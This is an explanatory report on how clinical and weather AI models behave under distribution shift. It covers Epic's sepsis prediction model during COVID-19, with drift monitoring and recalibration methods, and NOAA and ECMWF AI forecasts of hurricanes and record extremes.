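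Part of that rise reflects the smaller number of patients. If the hospitals had only sent home people who never set off an alert, the same 953 alerts would have fallen on 14% of the remaining patients. The other 6 percentage points came from additional alerts. The model may have been mistaking COVID-19 for sepsis, or the patients may have been sicker and more of them at risk of sepsis. The researchers did not measure accuracy, so their figures cannot distinguish between these explanations. People who were there said the meaning of a fever had changed, which is plausible, but the alert counts do not establish it.

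The case for switching the alerts off does not depend on their accuracy, because even accurate alerts can disrupt care when staff are short, as Wong, Cao and colleagues point out. Singh likewise said in the University of Michigan IHPI's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike* that even hospitals with ample resources can follow up only so many alerts, which is the saturation that Woods warned of.

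Nurses noticed the change, and the hospital paused the alerts between three and four weeks after its first COVID-19 patient. Across the 24 hospitals, the share of patients with an alert had stayed at 9% or 10% for two months, then reached 11% in the second week after the first case and 15% in the third. An automatic alarm set at one and a half times the usual level would probably have gone off in the third week, roughly a week before Michigan paused its alerts.

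### A weak model before the pandemic

With the alerts off, the hospital relied on doctors and nurses to spot sepsis. This fallback is sound as long as staff keep the skill. Losing the alerts probably did little harm, because the model had not been helping much.

*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) examined 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital between December 2018 and October 2019, before the pandemic. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of them. The model raised alerts in 6,971 stays (18%) but missed 1,709 of the septic patients (67%). About 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis, so staff would have had to check eight people to find one case.

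The researchers also calculated the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis scores higher than a randomly chosen patient without it. A coin toss gives 0.5 and a perfect model gives 1. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83, and the Michigan team found 0.63. Singh said that Epic's analysis was not wrong but defined sepsis differently, identifying cases from billing codes and dating onset to when a clinician intervened. In Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, Epic replied that a higher threshold would suit doctors and nurses better. A higher threshold would have reduced false alarms, but the model, which already missed 67% of cases, would have missed more.

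The model flagged 183 septic patients who had not received antibiotics in time, about one in fourteen of all septic patients. This is the most useful figure for judging the switch-off, because clinicians were already promptly treating the other septic patients it flagged. The proportion may have been different on the crowded wards of April 2020.

*Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra et al., 2024) examined this point using 77,582 Michigan hospital stays from 2018 to 2020. The model's AUC was 0.87 with every score up to discharge, 0.62 with only scores from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and 0.47, slightly worse than chance, with only scores from before clinicians had ordered any relevant test or treatment. The model's inputs included antibiotic orders, so part of its apparent skill came from detecting that a doctor had already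 acted. Some of the decline may also be because any model has less data to use early in a stay.

On the resilience curve, quality was already low when the pandemic arrived. The nurses complained about the excess alerts. Missing two thirds of cases was a more serious failure, but missed cases produce no alerts that could prompt complaints.

### The second version

These results are for the first version of Epic's model, which many hospitals have kept even though Epic has since revised it. Michigan resumed using that version after the pause and switched to version 2 in November 2024.

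Epic released version 2 of its sepsis model in 2022. The model consists of many small decision trees, each fitted to correct the errors of those before it, and each hospital can train it further on its own records. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) followed 227,091 patient visits in four health systems. Version 2's AUC ranged from 0.82 at Michigan to 0.92 at MetroHealth, a safety-net hospital in Cleveland. The first version, running silently on the same patients, scored between 0.65 and 0.84 and did worse at every site.

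Most alerts are still false. With the threshold set to catch 60% of cases, between 13% and 26% of flagged patients had sepsis. That threshold ranged from 14 at Michigan to 37 at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta, so a hospital that copied another's setting could miss many cases or raise too many alerts. The results also exclude the 30% of Michigan's sepsis cases that met the criteria within the patient's first hour, before a blood count was available. Epic advises against relying on version 2's scores that early.

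Epic told TechTarget in 2026 that the studies in a meta-analysis of its tools had largely tested its first-generation models. This is a fair defence of version 2, but as of August 2025 more than 100 health care organisations were still using the original sepsis model, while 95 were using the new one.

### Three kinds of distribution shift

Finlayson and colleagues sort the causes of distribution shift into changes in technology, in population and setting, and in behaviour. Their list is useful for spotting trouble, and includes new laboratory tests, hospital mergers and payment rules that reward doctors for recording sepsis. Choosing a remedy also requires knowing which part of the statistics has moved. Let x stand for a patient's data and y for whether the patient develops sepsis. The probability of any combination is then

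P(x, y) = P(x) × P(y | x)

where P(y | x) is the risk of sepsis for a patient with data x.

An input shift changes P(x) but not P(y | x). For example, if a city hospital takes over rural clinics, its patients may be older on average, but a 75-year-old with given readings has the same risk as before. The model's scores stay accurate as long as its training data included enough 75-year-olds.

Sepsis can also become more or less common even if patients with and without it look the same as before. This changes how far staff can trust an alert. In Michigan's test of version 2, 4.1% of patients had sepsis. The model detected 60% of these cases and correctly raised no alert for 83% of the other patients. Out of 1,000 patients, about 25 would have correct alerts and 163 would have false ones, so 13% of alerts would be correct. If sepsis became half as common, there would be about 12 correct alerts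 and 167 false ones, and only 7% would be correct, although the model would be no worse at telling the two groups apart.

The third possibility is that P(y | x) changes, so that the same readings carry a different risk. Finlayson and colleagues believe this happened with fevers. Michigan probably had all three shifts at once in April 2020, because the patients awaiting planned surgery had gone, the remaining patients were sicker, and a new disease was producing familiar symptoms.

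### Drift monitoring, step by step

To detect such shifts, a hospital first chooses a reference period in which someone has checked that the model worked, preferably a full year so that it includes a flu season. It then decides which quantities to track. Inputs and scores are available immediately, but accuracy can't be measured until outcomes are known. The monitoring team divides the range of each quantity into bins and records the share of patients in each bin. Every week or month, it compares the new shares with those from the reference period, and a named person investigates if the difference exceeds a set limit.

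A common measure of the difference is the population stability index (PSI). If e is the expected share of patients in a bin, taken from the reference period, and a is the actual share now, then

PSI = Σ (a − e) ln(a/e)

where the sum runs over all bins. When a bin grows, both factors are positive, and when it shrinks, both are negative, so every change adds to the total. The index is zero only if all the shares match.

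Suppose that in the reference period 80% of patients had low scores, 15% medium and 5% high, and that the shares are now 60%, 25% and 15%:

- low: (0.60 − 0.80) × ln(0.60/0.80) = 0.058
- medium: (0.25 − 0.15) × ln(0.25/0.15) = 0.051
- high: (0.15 − 0.05) × ln(0.15/0.05) = 0.110

The total is about 0.22. Half of it comes from the high bin, because the index responds to ratios and the number of high scores has tripled.

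By a rule of thumb from credit scoring, a PSI below 0.1 means little change, 0.1 to 0.25 calls for a closer look, and above 0.25 is serious. Hospitals should be cautious about using these limits. In the first weeks of the pandemic, the alert rate at the 24 hospitals doubled, which nurses found unmanageable. Dividing patients into those with and without an alert gives a PSI of 0.10 for that period, which would barely have counted as a change. Finer bins might have given a higher value, but a count of alerts, with a limit based on how many the staff can follow up, would have been more useful.

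The index also misses any shift that leaves the shares alone. In this invented example, a hospital has 1,000 patients a week and the relation between score and risk changes:

| Score | Patients | Sepsis cases before | Sepsis cases after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 800 | 8 | 18 |
| Medium | 150 | 15 | 15 |
| High | 50 | 20 | 10 |
| All | 1,000 | 43 | 43 |

The shares are the same in both periods, so the PSI is exactly zero. The total number of sepsis cases is also unchanged. Yet patients with high scores are now half as likely to have sepsis, and more than twice as many septic patients have low scores.

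### Checking scores against outcomes

Only comparing predictions with patients' outcomes reveals this kind of shift. A model is well calibrated if, for example, about 40% of the patients it assigns a 40% risk develop sepsis. In the example, the predicted risks for the three bins are 1%, 10% and 40%, and the new observed rates are 2.25%, 10% and 20%. The prediction for the high bin is clearly wrong, at twice the observed rate.

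Summary figures can again hide a large gap between predicted and observed risk in one bin. The average predicted risk and the average observed rate are both 4.3%. The expected calibration error, which is the average gap across bins weighted by the number of patients in each, is only 2 percentage points because so few patients are in the bin with the large gap. The team therefore has to check each bin separately, especially those that trigger alerts.

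Outcomes also arrive late. A hospital can see at once that a patient meets the criteria for sepsis, but it cannot record that a patient never developed sepsis until that patient leaves, and billing codes come later still. In Kamran and colleagues' data, the median stay was 86 hours for patients without sepsis and 268 hours for those with it, and a quarter of those with sepsis stayed more than three weeks. A team that counts only completed stays will at first underestimate how common sepsis is. If it waits for nearly all the outcomes, it will take about as long to learn of a problem as Michigan's nurses took to get the alerts switched off.

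Small case numbers further delay the detection of a decline in the model's performance. During the test of version 2, Michigan recorded about 78 sepsis cases a week. If the model catches 60% of them, chance alone can move the weekly rate by about 11 percentage points in either direction, so one bad week is weak evidence of a decline.

The team must also choose a definition of sepsis. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026, *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*) tested a locally trained version 2 on 198,494 visits to the nine hospitals of Mass General Brigham, a health system based in Boston. Under three standard definitions, the rate of sepsis was 2.9%, 2.0% and 1.2%, and the model's AUC was 0.89, 0.85 and 0.94, respectively. A hospital that changed definitions halfway through a year would see apparent drift even if nothing else had changed. Dutta and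 colleagues calculated accuracy week by week and detected no drift between March and August 2024, but those months had no disruption comparable to the start of the pandemic in spring 2020.

### When an alert changes the outcome

A sepsis model's accuracy is hardest to monitor when its alerts work, because each case that treatment prevents looks like a false alarm. Suppose that a model raises 100 alerts, and 20 of them concern patients who would develop sepsis if nobody intervened. Nurses respond, doctors give antibiotics early, and 8 of the 20 never meet the criteria for sepsis. The records then show 12 correct alerts instead of 20, so the model appears less accurate than it was.

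The bias can also be in the opposite direction. Dutta and colleagues' main definition, which Wong, Currey and colleagues also used, identifies a suspected infection partly by whether a doctor ordered cultures and antibiotics. If an alert prompts those orders for 10 more patients whose organs are failing for some other reason, they will be counted as septic and the alerts as correct. The total is then 22, which is close to the true 20 only because the two errors nearly cancel out.

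Wong, Currey and colleagues acknowledged that such effects may have inflated their results. To check, they compared sepsis rates before and after version 2 was introduced and found no significant difference. This is mildly reassuring, although two opposite effects could leave the rate unchanged.

A cleaner method is to run the model silently, calculating scores that no clinician sees, as Dutta and colleagues did before their hospitals decided whether to use it. Hospitals that already rely on alerts cannot easily do this. Wong, Currey and colleagues wanted to test both versions silently but could not, because the four health systems depended on the alerts for patient care. A pause in alerts like Michigan's offers a rare chance to test a model this way. Kamran and colleagues had scores for all of 2020, so the software seems to have kept scoring patients during the weeks when the alerts were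 off and could not have influenced treatment.

### How closely hospitals monitor their models

Health systems commonly adopt sepsis prediction tools without validating them on their own patients, according to Wong, Currey and colleagues, who cite a 2025 study of US hospitals.

The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) runs a large public hospital system. Its Office of Inspector General (VA OIG) published a preliminary memorandum in January 2026 warning that the health service had no formal process for reporting and tracking the risks of generative AI chat tools. VA OIG's later *Review of Generative Artificial Intelligence Chat Tools for Clinical Use* (2026) examined two general-purpose chat assistants that clinical staff used for patient care and records. The VA had not classed the assistants as high-impact, according to Nextgov/FCW's *VA’s AI chatbots not designated high-impact, despite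 clinical use, watchdog says* (2026).

Chat assistants differ from models that predict sepsis, so this is only indirect evidence about the latter, but one finding applies more broadly. U.S. Medicine reported that investigators searched the VA's patient safety reports and found no mention of AI, although the health service had 253 AI uses on its inventory and classed 68% of them as high-impact. The more likely explanation is that staff do not think to name a model as a cause, or cannot tell that one was involved, though it is possible that none of these uses ever contributed to an incident. The VA also has no way to find the records that staff wrote with AI, so it cannot go back and check them.

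Practice within the system varies. In *Evaluation of a Sepsis Alert System at a Veterans Affairs Medical Center*, Roberts, Akbar and colleagues (2024) tested a sepsis alert based on simple written rules before their hospital adopted it.

Radiology accounts for about 76% of the AI-enabled medical devices that the US Food and Drug Administration has authorised. *Operationalizing Real-Time Monitoring of Clinical AI* (Fang, Cheuy and colleagues, 2026) reports that most AI systems deployed in radiology lack robust monitoring. Hospitals mainly rely on occasional reviews of a small sample of cases that experts have labelled by hand. The paper proposes a method that needs no outcomes at the time of use. Five other models examine the same brain scan as the main model, and the radiologist sees how many agree with it. On nearly 3,000 scans, warnings based on this agreement helped when the main model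 reported a bleed. When it reported none and bleeds were rare, false warnings often outweighed the benefit.

This avoids waiting for outcomes, but it can fail in a situation like April 2020. Models trained on scans or records from before a change may agree with one another and all be wrong, which is another common-cause failure.

### Retraining as a remedy

After finding a shift, teams usually retrain the model on recent data, which Finlayson and colleagues recommend for most of the causes they list. The case for retraining is good when change is gradual. *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness* describes a sepsis model trained on intensive-care patients from 2008 to 2010 and tested on patients from 2017 to 2019. Per 100 patients, it missed one more case among the 11 with sepsis and raised seven more false alarms among the 89 without. A model that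 declines this slowly needs retraining only every year or two.

Hospitals must respond faster to a sudden shock, but they have less data to learn from. At the average rate in Kamran and colleagues' data, Michigan would have recorded about 100 sepsis cases in the three weeks after its first COVID-19 patient, many of them still without a final outcome. Dutta and colleagues trained their local model on about 250,000 visits. Michigan's patients in those weeks were also untypical because planned surgery had stopped, so a model fitted to them would have gone wrong again when surgical patients returned. Past data contain few examples of pandemics, as they do of unprecedented storms.

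If only the frequency of sepsis has changed, the hospital can recalibrate the model instead, which takes far less data. The team multiplies each patient's odds of sepsis by the ratio of the new overall odds to the old. If the rate doubles from 4% to 8%, the ratio is about 2.1, and a predicted risk of 20% becomes 34%. The correction depends on a single number, which the team can estimate reasonably well from a hundred cases. It does not correct for changes in how strongly a fever indicates sepsis.

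Retraining can also build a fault into the model. Finlayson and colleagues warn that a routine update of the record software may change what a stored value means. A model retrained after such an update will adapt to the wrong values and fail again when someone corrects them. They recommend finding the cause before retraining, because the data feed may need fixing rather than the model.

Successful treatment also damages later models, more slowly, by distorting the records used to train them. In the example of the 100 alerts, the records list 8 patients as free of sepsis because treatment after an alert prevented it. A new model trained on those records will rate similar patients as low risk, and may stop raising the alerts that protected them. Frequent retraining carries such errors from each round to the next. It can also prevent monitoring from detecting gradual change if the team resets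 the reference period each time, because each small step then looks normal.

Hospitals can guard against much of this by keeping one fixed reference period and having doctors review a sample of charts, so that some labels do not depend on orders an alert prompted. They can also run each new version silently beside the old one and test it on patients from before the shock as well as recent ones. These precautions take weeks or months. Finlayson and colleagues also list temporary deactivation among the remedies for unexpected events, and in April 2020 it was the only one available to Michigan within days.

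## AI weather forecasts and storms unlike those in the training data

The most destructive storms are rare in any archive, and some future storms will be stronger than any on record. Weather services therefore face a problem similar to the one Michigan's hospital faced with COVID-19, but they are better placed to handle it because they still run physics-based forecasts alongside the machine-learning ones.

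The US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) put three AI weather forecasting systems into operation in December 2025. The Artificial Intelligence Global Forecast System (AIGFS) produces a single forecast. AIGEFS produces an ensemble, a set of forecasts whose spread indicates how uncertain the forecast is. HGEFS combines that ensemble with NOAA's physics-based one. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) had already put its Artificial Intelligence Forecasting System (AIFS) into operation on 25 February 2025, according to *An update to ECMWF's machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS* (2025). The ensemble version followed in early July, according to ECMWF's *Newsletter #187*.

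### How a learned forecast works

Both kinds of forecast start from an "analysis", an estimate of the state of the whole atmosphere at one moment. A physics-based model then solves equations for motion, heat and moisture in short time steps. A learned model replaces the equations with a neural network that turns the current state into the state six hours later:

x(t + 6 h) = M(x(t), θ)

Here x is the state of the atmosphere, M is the network, and θ is its parameters, which developers adjusted in training until the outputs matched past weather as closely as possible. The data on past weather usually come from ERA5, ECMWF's reconstruction of the global atmosphere since 1940, which combines old observations with a physics-based model. The software feeds each output back in as the next input, so a 16-day forecast takes 64 steps.

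*The AIGFS, AIGEFS, and Hybrid GEFS (HGEFS) Applications* (Wang, Cui and colleagues, 2025) describes how NOAA's developers built the AIGFS by further training GraphCast, a Google DeepMind model, on NOAA's own analyses. An AIGFS forecast uses about 0.3% of the computing resources of the physics-based Global Forecast System (GFS) and finishes in roughly 40 minutes, according to a NOAA announcement reprinted in ECO Magazine as *NOAA Deploys New Generation of AI-Driven Global Weather Models*.

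Part of that saving comes from AIGFS's coarser grid, which has a spacing of 0.25 degrees (about 28 km at the equator), compared with 13 km for the GFS. Comparing the ensembles is fairer because both run at the same resolution. The AI ensemble needs about 9% of the computing that the conventional one uses.

The AI and physics-based ensembles each have 31 members. Both start from the same 31 slightly different analyses, but the AI members also use different sets of parameters that the developers saved during training. The hybrid ensemble combines the two, for 62 members in total. Wang and colleagues report that it consistently outperforms either one alone on the major atmospheric fields.

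NOAA has been less consistent about the AI ensemble on its own. In the launch announcement, it describes the ensemble's skill as comparable to that of the physics-based ensemble, but also credits it with extending useful forecasts by 18 to 24 hours. NOAA's *NCEP AIGEFS/HGEFS Operational Verification* repeats the second claim.

### Better tracks and weaker storms

When NOAA launched AIGFS, it disclosed that the model forecast the tracks of tropical cyclones better than the GFS at longer range but did worse on their intensity. The hybrid also improved on the physics-based ensemble for hurricane tracks but did worse on intensity. ECMWF acknowledges in *2025 forecast evaluation met with positive feedback* that its AI model also underestimates intensity, even though the model's errors on most other variables are 5% to 15% lower than those of the physics-based model.

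One cause is that developers train many of these networks to minimise squared error, and the forecast with the lowest expected squared error is an average of everything that might happen. Suppose that in three days a hurricane's centre will be at one of two points, with equal probability. The pressure will be 920 hectopascals (hPa) at the centre and 1,000 hPa at the other point. The forecast that minimises expected squared error is 960 hPa at both points. Lower pressure means a stronger storm, so the map shows two moderate storms instead of one very strong one.

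The training data add to the problem because the core of a hurricane is small compared with ERA5's grid cells, so the storms in the archive are already too weak. Local 10's *AI weather models changing the hurricane forecast game* (2026) attributes much of the European model's error to this. Google avoids this weakness in its hurricane model by adding the recorded maximum winds of past storms to the training data.

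ECMWF's *Evaluating training strategies in tropical cyclone forecasts* describes an experiment in which a model trained to stay accurate over many consecutive steps, like the operational AIFS, greatly improved track forecasts but made storms far too weak. A version without that last stage of training kept most of the improvement in tracks. It also matched the physics-based model on intensity, and beat it more than 36 hours ahead. The intensity problem therefore comes at least partly from how developers train the model, which they can change.

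NOAA and ECMWF have both since tried to improve their AI forecasts of cyclone intensity. NOAA upgraded AIGFS on 27 July 2026, replacing the squared-error target with one less prone to blurring. The upgrade improves cyclone intensity forecasts, according to the National Weather Service's *Implementation of the Artificial Intelligence Global Forecast System (AIGFS) upgrade (v1.1)* (2026), although the notice gives no figures. A week later, *Improving tropical cyclone intensity forecasts with a simple AI correction* (Maier-Gerber, Cook and colleagues, 2026) presented ECMWF's remedy, a small add-on that adjusts the finished forecast. In tests on the storms of 2025, the add-on cut the intensity error to a third of its previous size, according to Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026). However, it applies only to the single forecast, and professional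 forecasters rely more on the ensemble, which still makes storms too weak.

AIGFS's weakness in forecasting hurricane winds is much less dangerous than a failure that nobody notices. Hurricanes come every year, and specialists measure them closely. NOAA also told forecasters about the problem on the first day, so they could use AIGFS for the track and other guidance for the wind.

### The hurricane seasons of 2025 and 2026

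The National Hurricane Center first used AI models in real time in 2025. *Forecast Verification Report* (Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues, 2026) compared that year's forecasts with the storms' actual paths. In the Atlantic, the Center's official track forecasts were more accurate than those of every model except Google DeepMind's, which did slightly better from 12 to 72 hours ahead. The forecasters were also better than the models at predicting rapid intensification, when a storm strengthens sharply within a day or so.

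Local 10 reported that ECMWF's AI model had lower track errors that season than even the official forecast, but that its intensity forecasts showed no skill, meaning they were no better than a simple baseline built from past storms. The physics-based GFS had its worst hurricane season in over two decades. Its forecasts showed Hurricane Melissa turning away too early, before it reached Jamaica.

In 2026, Google's model extended its lead in forecasting storm tracks. Through 6 September, its five-day track errors were up to 30% smaller than the official forecast's. Its intensity forecasts were only about as accurate as the official ones, and both were less accurate than those from HCCA, a method that blends several models and corrects each for its known biases. Google's results provide little evidence about how well the government systems perform. Local 10 notes that the season's figures left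 out both of ECMWF's models, and Google's model handles intensity, which matters most here, differently from AIGFS.

Hurricane Isaias, which struck the Florida panhandle on 9 October 2026 as a Category 2 storm, gives some direct evidence. In an analysis by the company HurriLab, reported in *New Post-Isaias Analyses Show Not All AI Models are Created Equal* (Lowry, 2026), the AI ensembles of NOAA and ECMWF predicted the storm's track much more accurately than their physics-based counterparts. The physics-based ensembles put landfall too far west and at least 24 hours too late, which could have misled people about how long they had to evacuate. The analysis is preliminary and covers one storm of moderate strength.

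The evidence on ordinary weather is broader. Shi, Bentley and colleagues (2026), in *Development of Operational Verification Capability*, found that the first version of AIGFS reproduced the large-scale pattern of high and low pressure significantly better than the GFS did and had a smaller temperature bias over the contiguous United States. The public has been able to follow such comparisons on NOAA's website since June 2026.

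Evacuation planners need forecasts that are consistent from one update to the next as well as accurate. When Hurricane Lowell approached Hawaii in September 2026, Google's model had the smallest track errors overall, but its early forecasts shifted from side to side, while the official forecast moved steadily east. James Franklin, a former branch chief at the Hurricane Center, judged that the official forecast had settled on the right track sooner. An official who has to order an evacuation may be better off with a slightly less accurate forecast that doesn't reverse itself every six hours.

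### Removing strong cyclones from the training data

These seasons tested the models on storms that resembled earlier ones. Even the three Category 5 hurricanes of 2025 had many predecessors in the archive. *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* (Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues, 2025) tested how models handle a storm without predecessors by removing similar storms from the training data. A "gray swan" is a physically possible event so rare that the training data do not contain it.

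The researchers used ERA5 data from 1979 to 2015 and FourCastNet, an AI weather model that takes relatively little computing power to train. They prepared five training sets and trained five models on each, for a total of 25, starting from different random parameters.

| Version | Left out of the training data |
|---|---|
| Full | Nothing |
| noTC | Every moment when pressure anywhere in the tropics fell below 988 hPa, roughly a Category 3 storm or stronger |
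| Rand | An equal number of moments picked at random, none with such a storm |
| noWP | Moments with such a storm in the western Pacific |
| noNA | Moments with such a storm in the North Atlantic |

The noTC training set was a quarter smaller than the full one, so any failure could have come from having less data. Rand served as the control for this.

The researchers then tested the models on 20 storms from 2018 to 2023 that they treated as Category 5 because their pressure fell below 970 hPa. For each storm, they ran every model from 51 slightly different starting states, for a total of 5,100 forecasts per version. Full and Rand did about equally well. Both forecast the strengthening fairly accurately but made the storms somewhat too weak.

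The noTC models failed to predict the rapid intensification of Hurricane Lee in 2023, when its winds increased by 85 miles per hour within 24 hours. Every noTC forecast showed the storm weakening at first and then slowly strengthening again, and none had its central pressure fall below 980 hPa in five days. When the researchers started the noTC models from storms that were already stronger than any in the training data, the forecasts weakened them towards the range in that data. An emergency manager using the forecasts would have prepared for a moderate Category 3 hurricane, and nothing in the forecast would have indicated that it was wrong.

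Standard tests did not reveal the fault either. The noTC models matched the full ones on global weather, on weaker cyclones and even on the tracks of the Category 5 storms. The measures they passed included the kind of large-scale pattern score that Shi and colleagues used for AIGFS. A weather service could therefore approve a model with this fault and discover it only when a Category 5 storm arrived. Shi and colleagues plan to develop new measures designed for AI models.

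The noTC training data contained pressures this low in mid-latitude winter storms, but those examples did not help. Pressure and wind are related differently in the two kinds of storm, because winter storms get their energy from contrasts between warm and cold air, while hurricanes get theirs from moisture condensing over warm water.

Training on strong cyclones from another ocean did help. The noWP and noNA models forecast strengthening in all the storms they were tested on in the basin left out of their training, and many of the forecasts went well below 970 hPa. They were less accurate than the full models overall, but noWP did about as well for 3 of the 13 western Pacific storms. For a weather service, a hurricane that would be unprecedented in the Atlantic but not in the Pacific is therefore less of a concern than one stronger than any previous storm in any ocean.

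Sun and colleagues also checked whether the forecasts obeyed a physical law. Above the lowest layer of air, the inward push of pressure in a cyclone nearly balances the outward effects of its rotation and the Earth's:

g ∂Z/∂r = V²/r + fV

Here g is gravity, Z is the height of a surface of constant pressure, r is the distance from the storm's centre, V is the wind speed around the centre, and f is a term for the Earth's rotation. ERA5's storms satisfy this balance, but within about 200 km of the centre, the forecasts of the full and noTC models violated it to a similar degree. The full models' success therefore did not depend on having learned the balance, and noTC's failure to learn it does not explain its poor forecasts. The simpler explanation is that noTC's training data had no examples of strong cyclones.

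The researchers tested only FourCastNet, though they expect the result to hold for newer models that learn in the same way. The gap between the training data and the test storms was also much wider than is likely in operational use. The noTC models had to extrapolate from Category 2 to Category 5, while a model trained on every storm since 1979 would have to extrapolate only slightly beyond the strongest of them. The noTC forecasts did go slightly beyond their training data, reaching about 980 hPa when the lowest pressure in that data was 988 hPa. It is not known whether a current model could extrapolate far enough to forecast a record-breaking storm.

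### The dispute over record-breaking extremes

Less extreme records are set all the time, and researchers disagree about how well AI models forecast them. Zhang and colleagues (2026) evaluated forecasts of record-breaking heat, cold and wind worldwide. According to their critics' summary, the AI models forecast too few records and underestimated how extreme they were, especially for heat. HRES, ECMWF's high-resolution physics-based forecast, did better. Several earlier case studies had reached similar conclusions, for example about maximum winds in storms outside the tropics.

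Two papers from 2026 object to the comparison. In *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events*, Biegert, Allen and colleagues point out that Zhang and colleagues scored the forecasts only on occasions when a record had occurred, which creates a problem statisticians call the forecaster's dilemma. Suppose 10 days out of 1,000 set records. One forecaster predicts a record on 100 days and is right on 9. Another predicts a record on 8 days and is right on 6. On the 10 record days alone, the first forecaster looks better, although 91 of the 100 warnings were false.

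Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat*, add that AI and physics-based forecasts have different targets. A single forecast from an AI model trained on squared error estimates the average of the possible outcomes, which is milder than the extremes. The physics-based model HRES simulates one possible course of the weather, so its forecast can reach a record or overshoot it.

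Zhang and colleagues also evaluated the AI models against ERA5 but HRES against ECMWF's operational analyses. This flaw doesn't explain the result, because HRES still did better when they used the same analyses for both.

Biegert and colleagues wanted to measure how much a forecast reveals about extremes once someone has corrected its habitual errors. They used a year of forecasts from three AI models and HRES. At each place, they replaced every forecast value with a probability distribution fitted to what had actually happened after similar forecasts. The only constraint was that a higher forecast could not produce a lower distribution. They then scored the distributions with

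∫ (F(z) − 1{y ≤ z})² dz, from the threshold t upwards

where F(z) is the forecast probability of an outcome no higher than z, and 1{y ≤ z} is 1 if the actual outcome y was no higher than z and 0 otherwise. A lower score is better. Ordinary days count too, because any probability placed above the threshold on such a day worsens the score, so the method penalises false alarms.

By this measure, GraphCast beat HRES for every variable, type of record and lead time. The score is only "potential", though, because the researchers fitted the correction to the same year they scored. When they fitted it to earlier years for one AI model and HRES, the ranking mostly held for the most extreme 1% of values, but the achieved scores fell further short of the potential scores for rarer events. In a parallel study of 2022, they found that HRES was ahead at short lead times and that no model was consistently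 ahead after that. The AI models mainly missed records, while HRES mainly raised false alarms.

Wessel and colleagues compared ensembles rather than single forecasts, which is closer to how weather services work. They tested two of Google's AI ensembles against ECMWF's physics-based one on temperatures over land in 2022. For record heat three days ahead, the AI ensembles' Brier scores were 24% and 21% lower than the physics-based ensemble's. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and what happened, so lower is better. Between 39% and 45% of heat records were hotter than every member of the physics-based ensemble predicted, compared with 9% to 17% for the better AI ensemble.

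That last contrast overstates the AI ensembles' advantage. A standard statistical correction, of a kind many weather services already apply, reduced the physics-based ensemble's misses to between 9% and 16%. But the corrected ensemble predicted too many records, and its probabilities improved by only 14%, so the AI ensembles still performed better.

The result also depends on which dataset the forecasts are judged against. ECMWF's operational analyses contained 795,818 local heat records in 2022 and ERA5 contained 622,799, but only 317,268 were in both. The AI ensembles lost their consistent lead when judged against ERA5 but regained it when judged against readings from 5,778 weather stations, with improvements of 7% to 19%. Even so, about half of the records at those stations were hotter than any AI ensemble member forecast.

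Most of the apparent contradiction disappears once it is clear what each test measures:

| Test | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | When a record occurred, how close was the single forecast? |
| Biegert and colleagues | How much does a single forecast reveal about extremes after correction? |
| Wessel and colleagues | Over all days, how good were an ensemble's probabilities of record heat? |
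| Sun and colleagues | Can a model forecast a cyclone stronger than any in its training data? |

A single AI forecast will tend to be too mild, as Zhang and colleagues show, so a duty forecaster should not take it at face value. A service that uses AI ensembles can take some confidence from the results of Wessel and colleagues, at least for heat.

However, the replies do not answer Sun and colleagues. Wessel and colleagues defined a record separately for each grid cell, month and hour, so one year contained hundreds of thousands of them. A record temperature for London may be unremarkable in Madrid, so the training data probably contain many similar situations, much as the Atlantic storms helped with forecasting the Pacific ones. Wessel and colleagues themselves leave open whether AI models can forecast cyclones or extreme rain beyond the historical record.

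### Why unlike models make better backups

NOAA's hybrid is an example of redundancy through unlike models, the remedy that Avižienis and colleagues recommended against design faults. Its benefit for accuracy follows from a short calculation. Take two equally good forecasts whose errors average zero. Each error has variance σ², and the correlation between the errors is r. The variance of the averaged forecast's error is

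(σ² + σ² + 2rσ²) / 4 = σ² (1 + r) / 2

At r = 1 the two forecasts always make the same mistake, so averaging them doesn't reduce the error. At r = 0.9 the average has 0.95 times the error variance of a single forecast, and its typical error, the square root of the variance, is 2.5% lower. At r = 0.3 the average has 0.65 times the variance, and its typical error is 19% lower.

The same reasoning shows why the hybrid can reduce error more than a larger ensemble of one kind. Suppose, for illustration, that the errors of any two members of the same kind have a correlation of 0.9. Averaging 31 such members leaves 0.903 of a single member's error variance, and averaging 62 leaves 0.902. If NOAA instead adds 31 members of another kind, whose errors have a correlation of 0.5 with the first group's, the fraction drops to 0.70.

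Wang and colleagues' summary does not give the correlation (r) between the errors of the hybrid's two halves, but NOAA could easily calculate it from its forecast archive. If the halves are equally accurate and the hybrid has 80% of the error variance of either one, r is 0.6.

Averaging can also do harm when one forecast is worse than the other. At r = 0.9, an equal-weight average beats the better forecast only if the other's typical error is no more than about 5% larger, compared with 46% at r = 0.3. The formula also assumes that neither forecast is biased. If the physics-based half gets a hurricane's winds right on average and the AI half makes them 20 knots too weak, the average will be 10 knots too weak. This probably explains why the hybrid was worse than the physics-based ensemble on hurricane intensity but better on nearly everything else. HCCA avoids much of this problem by correcting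 each model before blending them.

For resilience, the disagreement between the physics-based and AI models may be more useful than their average. Before Isaias, the physics-based models tended to predict a slow, weak storm heading west, and the AI models a faster, stronger one heading east. A forecaster could see days in advance that one group was wrong, without waiting for the outcome as a hospital must with sepsis predictions. Averaging the forecasts would have hidden the disagreement by putting landfall between the two.

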